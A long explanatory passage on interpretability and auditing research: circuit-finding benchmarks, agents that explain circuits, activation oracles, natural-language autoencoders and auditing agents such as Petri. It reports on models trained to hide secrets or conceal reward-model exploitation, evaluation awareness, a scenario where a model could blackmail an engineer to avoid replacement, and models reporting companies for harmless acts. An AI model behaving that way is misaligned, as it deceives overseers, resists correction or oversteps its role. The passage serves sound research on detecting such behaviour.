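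A gradient method called EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every edge, which the gradient methods approximate, scored 0.02 there but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are patched together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

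MIB fixes the comparison prompt for every task prompt because the comparison largely defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the comparison prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right name.

### A comparison that hides part of the circuit

In the sentence about Mary and John, the second name is repeated. Three early heads in GPT-2 Small write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to avoid that name. Suppose one head carries only this signal and another copies the answer to the end of the sentence. The table shows what patching each of these two heads should do to the original prompt's completion.

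| Comparison prompt | Head that marks the repeated name's position | Head that copies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | No effect (second name in both) | Effect (copies "Alice") |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | No effect (second name in both) | Effect (copies "John") |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Effect (marks the first name) | Effect (copies "John") |
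| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Effect (marks the first name) | No effect (copies "Mary" in both) |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | Effect (no repeated name to mark) | Effect (copies another name) |

The first two comparisons change the names but keep the repeated name in second place, so patching the position head does nothing. ACDC would delete that head's edges, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use position. In the fourth comparison, patching the position head makes later heads avoid the first name, Mary, so the model shifts towards "John". But the copying head seems irrelevant, because it copies "Mary" either way.

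In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast it with, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam and not Eve, why the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away, and each version needs a different answer. "Why does the model write 'Mary'?" also leaves the alternatives unstated. One circuit may explain why it writes "Mary" and not "John", and a larger one may explain why it writes a name at all.

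For patching, a researcher has to specify the alternative input as well as the alternative answer. The second and third comparisons in the table both contrast "Mary" with "John", but only the third reveals the position head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises small changes to the input for exploring what each component tracks. It recommends confirming a circuit with a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly uses.

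The same effect explains ACDC's poor results on the tiny models. One of them computes the share of letters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with zeros removes the position information, but replacing it with the value from a comparison prompt leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC and two other algorithms against the edges that matter under zeros, even though the algorithms were patching with comparison prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored them against the edges that matter under comparison prompts, and all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

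### One circuit, many scores

Removing or replacing part of a model's computation is called ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test of a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model into units
- whether to replace whole units or single edges
- what to replace them with (zeros, noise, an average, or values from another prompt)
- whether to do so at every word position
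- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues reported that their name-completion circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. They measured this by replacing whole heads outside the circuit with average values at specific word positions. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero. Replacing single edges at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best, yet it gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

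Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on the first and 1.5 on the second. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. Calculating each percentage first gives 50% and 150%, which average 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

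Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, researchers who define a circuit by its edges should test it by replacing edges. Other choices depend on what the researchers want to know. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model expect a name, and with averages if it is meant to cover only how the model picks which name. Faithfulness scores aren't arbitrary, but they are meaningful only alongside the method that produced them.

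Averages also hide differences between prompts. The name-completion circuit matches the full model on average, but on many individual prompts its score is far too high or too low. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered on average about 60% of its performance on a question. Such a circuit could explain one surprising answer, but someone who wants to know how the model handles a class of questions would still have to find out what the individual circuits have in common.

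### One question, many circuits

Even with all these choices fixed, there may be no single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. One program could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and where.

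A search of one network found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with its activations. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation to accept, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation because its circuit has one extra unit.

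XOR is an easy test to pass because it has only four input combinations. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should exclude many more circuits. The experiments partly support this, because networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends there.

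Whether it matters that the XOR network has 85 circuits depends on the purpose, a view for which Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output can use any of them. An engineer who wants to repair a fault by changing one unit has more reason to worry, because the circuits disagree about which units perform the computation.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and search for it in the model, although, as with formal verification, someone first has to write the hypothesis down. MIB tests this way whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, researchers replace the supposed "carry" signal with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With a method trained to find the signal, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time at the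 best layer, and Gemma-2 35%. Such low scores could mean that the models don't carry the one, or that researchers looked for the signal in the wrong place.

### An agent explains the parts

ACDC and its successors return heads and edges but don't explain what those components do. Haklay and colleagues tested whether their agent could explain them, using six circuits that researchers had already explained.

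| Task | Model | Parts | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name completion | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Later year ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms ("Chief Executive Officer" to "CEO") | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colours of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

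For each part, the agent starts with results from ten prompts that show where a head attends and which words its output favours. It then works through rounds of hypotheses and experiments. Its instructions require some patching and include a warning that when patching has no effect, the part may be irrelevant or the two prompts may carry the same information, and only further comparisons can show which. Unlike ACDC, the agent can write those comparisons itself. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones.

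Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of results, including results from patching with ten randomly chosen comparison prompts, and asked for a description in a single pass. This baseline did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the human explanations but didn't consistently match them.

The agent's experiments may still have been worthwhile, because this test could hardly measure what they added. GPT-5 only had to pick the closest of two to seven published descriptions, so a rough description could score as well as a precise one. The agent reported, for example, that one name-copying head responds to people's names but not to companies. If that is right, the finding adds to the published description but doesn't raise the score.

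### When the published answer is wrong

More seriously, some of the published descriptions are doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

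The label has some basis, since 42% is far more than chance would give in a text of any length, and the earlier researchers were describing only the head's role in name completion. But the head fits its label less than half the time, so it doesn't have the single function that the label implies. An agent would lose marks for describing this head accurately, because its answer would disagree with the experts', but it would pass if it repeated their label.

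The box task has the same problem on a larger scale. Forty heads share the label "value fetcher", which implies that they attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to that object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. Anyone who treats published labels as the correct answers also adopts the earlier researchers' decision to give each group of heads one role.

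### Memory or experiment?

A model can also match a published answer because that answer was in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the circuit's heads by number, mostly correctly, with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published work. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. For the box task, it didn't recall the published results but guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example.

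To find out how much the experiments contributed, the researchers mixed each result with a shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy on name completion barely changed until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline. If Claude were relying on memory alone, accuracy should have stayed the same at every $\alpha$, so both were using the results. Up to 0.7, Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory, or it may have picked out the real patterns despite the noise, since they recur across prompts, unlike shuffled ones. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

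Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

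JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the divergence that ACDC uses. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, and a grouping scores well if heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group.

On the five tasks where they applied the measure, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 and the baseline's from −0.09 to 0.02, so again neither was clearly ahead. Groupings that scored well tended to agree with the experts', except for name completion in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. The measure can help a researcher choose between runs of an agent, but it checks only which heads belong together, not whether the agent describes each group correctly.

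### Testing on circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that no one has described in print. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers that researchers trained to follow known programs, such as sorting a list or counting. Their circuits have 163 parts in total, about two each. The paper's agent, HyVE, receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It observes each part, writes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the part one of five roles, describes it, and infers what the whole circuit does.

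| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common role would be right 44% of the time, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model did well on them.

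The models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample of 17 parts, almost every hypothesis from the three proprietary models followed from what they had observed. But for one part of a spam detector, the hypothesis was that it combined information from earlier words, and the planned experiment didn't test whether that information was combined. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often failed to run them because of errors in its code. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but working code doesn't help if the experiment can't refute the hypothesis.

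A correct answer doesn't show that an agent tested anything. On 31 of the circuits, the researchers gave Claude Code the same information as HyVE, but without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12, it only observed the activations, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. In those four cases, the agent could report only what the circuit computes, although the user had asked how it works.

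The researchers then tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Some of its parts carry signals that correlate with the answer but have little effect on it. Claude described eight parts correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the tasks of the small circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to a real one.

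## Asking in plain language what a model's activations contain

Circuit-finding tools need a comparison prompt, a measure and a list of components, but a newer family of tools needs only some activations and, in most cases, a question in English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. Users of an activation oracle don't have to design an experiment, but the answer can depend heavily on how they word the question.

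### How an oracle learns to answer

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder symbols, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds one of the target model's activations to the oracle's own, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

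Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation from the target model. The oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- *Questions about instructions* (64,000). The target model had an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle saw activations from the conversation and answered questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
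- *Yes-or-no questions* (336,000). For the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy", one question was "Is this statement true?"
- *Nearby text* (600,000). The oracle had to write the words that came just before or after the activations.

The researchers knew the right answer to every example, and they kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers roughly equal. They didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the questions about instructions encourage guessing, because many are about details that the activations may not contain. To create replacement questions, they have Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that could plausibly be answered from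 the first part's activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the oracle recovered it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

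The questions in these tests gave the oracle a lot of help. Questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?" and "What does the extra hidden instruction say exactly, word for word?" specified what kind of secret to look for, and the secret was always there. For each task, the researchers wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it has a secret word and has no solved cases for testing different wordings.

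A general question did work in another test. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after that training. They asked only, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigating agent that read the answers and could also question the models scored an average of 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic of the training. A score of 3 or more required noticing that something was wrong with the model.

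Huang and colleagues developed *predictive concept decoders* in 2025. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez explains that one part of the system reduces the target model's activations to 16 concepts, and the answering model has to predict the target model's behaviour from those concepts alone. A user can therefore trace an answer back to the concepts. If a decoder reports deception but all 16 concepts are about cookery, the user has reason to doubt the answer. Barez objects that a system trained to predict accurately may still produce explanations that sound right without helping an expert to catch errors.

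### A description that nobody asked for

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, removed the user's question altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system of two modules, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser reads one activation, $h$, and writes a description of it, $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both modules for keeping the average error small:

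$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

$\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the quality of the rebuilding as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0 and reconstructing every activation perfectly scores 1.

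This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Opus passages of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness", and the style of the summaries survives the later training. So the researchers chose a question once, before anyone used the tool, and it affects every description the tool writes.

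| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in training | Kinds of question and answer | Layer, style of description |
| Chosen for each use | Layer, tokens, wording of the question | Tokens |
| Decided when reading the output | Whether the answer is true | Which claims matter, and whether they are true |

The choice of tokens matters because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

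Their study of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, illustrates the last row of the table. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's replies and had another model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They asked the judge about the descriptions instead of the activations, but still had to word the question carefully so that the judge would accept "this is a safety evaluation context" and reject descriptions that merely mentioned the format of an exam.

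On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such description, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test in its replies. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also had one, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, although the percentages don't measure how strongly Opus believes it is in a test.

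The method also missed test awareness that Opus stated openly. In a scenario where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The randomly chosen tokens were seldom near those remarks, but even the descriptions of tokens that were nearby showed no awareness. An auditor who finds no test awareness in the descriptions therefore can't conclude that the model had none.

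### What the autoencoders found in audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, Opus replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop Opus from replying in Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples.

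Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have led an oracle to the same observation. An oracle asked directly whether the model thought the user was Russian could have guessed yes. This is a real advantage of unprompted descriptions, but the example doesn't show that the tool can find a problem without any direction, since the researchers were already looking at a transcript with an obvious fault.

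A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model for hidden behaviour, passed if it established that Haiku had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

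Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could pass the test without seeing any of Haiku's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help in any version of the test. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a simple search usually found the invented study, and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents discovered, but mainly helped them see what the biases had in common.

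Two aspects of the set-up made success easier than it would be in a real audit. The autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, so it had already learned about the invented study. The researchers also trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Auditors who don't know what they are looking for would have no such earlier finding to help them choose the right layer.

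### False details

The descriptions often contain wrong details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description contained the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of annals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the original texts and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilding improved.

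A false detail can survive training because it may still help the reconstructor. Deleting false claims related to the text damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting unrelated false claims. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but the differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore give more weight to those claims and to general themes. But they could test these rules only on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The rules may work less well for the claims an auditor cares more about, such as "the model suspects a test".

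### How much the wording matters

The clearest measurement comes from *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026). Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo took 16 of those replies and gave an oracle the activations from the words that stated the recommendation, where the answer should have been easy to read. Jo varied only the question put to the oracle.

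| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

An auditor who had tried only the top question would have concluded that the oracle couldn't read the answer. Jo suggests that the bottom question works better because it resembles the yes-or-no questions in the oracle's training. It also forces a choice. When Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, including recipes and arithmetic, the oracle chose "drive" in 19 of the 23 cases where it gave a clear answer. Jo needed these unrelated prompts to discover that only "walk" was an informative answer. The experiment covers one model and one task, but the effect is large.

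Naming the possible answers also helped in a much larger study, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), which tested four oracles on models with secret words. The oracles gave more correct answers when they scored each of 20 candidate words than when they wrote freely, and one oracle gave more than twice as many. Scoring always returns one of the 20 words, even if the secret isn't on the list. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. In one pair of examples, the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

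Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. For example, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests a motive. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a made-up story about users choosing the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. The researchers think a question gives an oracle a cue for building a false answer, although their simple training recipe probably made the problem worse.

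Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When asked to detect sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle answered correctly only half the time. But the difference between the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83, so it was detecting a signal that didn't show in its written answers. The order of the options may also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the two options and averaging the results.

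These experiments show that wording affects an oracle's answers. They are weaker evidence that oracles follow leading questions, because none of them changes only the question's assumptions. Jo's three questions differ in both form and content, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared a "why" question with a yes-or-no question.

### What is the model hiding?

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is withholding something. If the auditor asks an oracle, "What is the model hiding?", any direct answer will name something hidden. If the oracle always gives such an answer, the auditor has no reason to change that estimate. "Is the model hiding anything? If not, answer 'nothing'" is a better question, but only if the oracle answers "nothing" when the model is hiding nothing.

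Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, show how badly this approach can fail. They gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then asked an oracle whether the model was missing information.

| What the model had | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
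| Incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the words at the point of reading copied from the complete version | 57% |

If the same rates held for hidden information, a "yes" would raise the auditor's estimate from 10% to only about 13%:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.78}{0.10 \times 0.78 + 0.90 \times 0.59} \approx 0.13$$

An answer of "nothing" would lower the estimate to about 6%. Even this small shift may be due to the wording of the model's reasoning, because it disappears when the words at the point of reading are the same. With the 57% from the last row, a "yes" leaves the estimate just under 10%.

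The fallback answer that a question offers also needs thought. Some of Jakkli and colleagues' questions ended "if no say not sure", so "not sure" could mean either that the oracle found nothing or that it couldn't tell. The oracle often ignored this instruction and replied that "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which is true of most mathematics problems. Across 77 readings, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic.

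They also considered asking whether a model is hiding information while it gives a censored answer about Chinese politics. The oracle distinguished sensitive topics from harmless ones every time. But it was a modified copy of Qwen3, which already contains the censored facts, and a question that mentions organ harvesting reveals the hidden information. On some of these prompts the oracle did better with no activations at all. An auditor should therefore ask the oracle the same question with activations from the suspicious reply, with activations from a harmless reply, and with no activations, because a "yes" in all three cases gives no information about the model.

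An answer of "nothing" can also be wrong because the oracle has learned not to report what is there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, expecting that this might make them specialists. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified model named the hidden word 94% of the time, and oracles trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, though the word was still detectable inside them. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only the suspect model on which to train an oracle.

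### Cheap questions, checked answers

Advocates of these tools accept that many answers are wrong, but argue that asking takes so little effort that people can ask many questions and check the answers that matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model in about ten hours on one GPU. They could then ask it a single question instead of using procedures that other researchers had tuned by hand for each task.

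Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. A single try was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept answers in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were right, which is useful to an auditor who can tolerate many blanks. The researchers' changes to training also raised a combined score for avoiding invented content from 68.8% to 84.6%, and supplying activations from more tokens reduced invented content further.

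Repeating a question removes only the errors that vary between tries. An oracle biased towards "drive" on a recipe could easily say "drive" ten times. Every model in Bauer and colleagues' test also had a secret word, so the 94.3% doesn't measure how often the filter would accept an invented secret for a model that had none.

Experiments are a stronger check. Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about someone who grabbed a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit before Opus began that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Opus's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house", although they reported an overall success rate of only about half. The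 result supports the claim that Opus had planned the rhyme, which rereading the description could not have done.

A check can also correct an alarming first impression. In another test, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers traced which features had influenced that answer and found that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied mainly on its own figure. An auditor who had asked an oracle "Is the model deceiving the user?" might have received a "yes" and not investigated further.

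## Auditing agents: searching for a fault nobody has named

An auditor who asks an activation oracle for a model's secret word must already suspect that it has one. Auditors checking a model before its release usually have no such specific suspicion and want to know whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers have begun to give this search to auditing agents. Nobody has a full list of a real model's faults to score the agents against, so most tests use models in which researchers have planted a fault.

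### A game with a hidden objective

An early test of this kind used human auditors. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an "auditing game" that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran that year. A red team trained the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly exploits reward-model biases, and four teams of researchers who knew nothing about this training then investigated it. Anthropic later used the same model to test its natural-language autoencoders.

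The teams first explored freely. The red team then gave them one of the model's odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 supposed biases.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Among other things, they chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy) and studied its SAE features. The decisive step was finding the few training documents about reward models. Only the team without access to the training data failed.

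In the best-performing team, one researcher found those documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well, because the sentence was a lucky guess at what the documents were about. The team's success was therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

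The two methods gave different results when the researchers started from a symptom. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for text similar to the recipe found only more recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model wrote it were about reward-model bias. The researchers could use the SAE to get from the symptom to the cause without the good guess at the cause that text search required.

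The teams' question was also less open than the one a company faces when it audits a new model. Unlike the company, the teams knew that the model had a fault, had received a symptom, and had learned from the red team's request that several symptoms shared one cause.

### Agents take over

A human auditor can play such a game only once, because afterwards the auditor knows the answer. An agent can start afresh any number of times. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, built three agents, which differ in how much a person tells them:

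- The *investigator* can chat with the target, search its training data and read its internals, and has to discover a hidden goal.
- The *evaluation agent* receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it.
- The *red-teaming agent* holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for concerning behaviour of any kind.

The investigator solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That is less impressive than it sounds. If runs were independent, just four of them would have a 43% chance of including at least one success:

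$$1-(1-0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

Since Bricken and colleagues pooled many investigators, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling sometimes left out a correct answer. The researchers also developed and tested the investigator on the same model, so its results may not carry over to other models.

The evaluation agent was far more reliable. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many transcripts for a person to review. These rates come from different tasks and can't be compared precisely, but the evaluation agent had a much easier job because it knew what to look for.

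### Petri: from a paragraph to a conversation

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of red-teaming. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Petri* that building each test by hand takes so long that researchers can test only a handful of behaviours and will probably miss much of what matters.

A Petri user writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario or concern. From this description, an auditor model invents a user, writes the target's system prompt and starts a conversation. The auditor makes up the results of any tools the target calls, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

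By Anthropic's account, people still form a hypothesis, for example that models will resort to blackmail to preserve their goals, and then design a scenario in which it could happen, such as an AI that oversees email at a fictional company. Petri automates most of the work that follows. In the first large trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models and acknowledged that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many possible edge cases.

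One result from that trial shows how much a finding can depend on the scenario. Several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. Anthropic varied the scenario one factor at a time and found that the models were much less likely to try this when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A researcher who had written only scenarios with real wrongdoing might have concluded that the models were weighing the harm.

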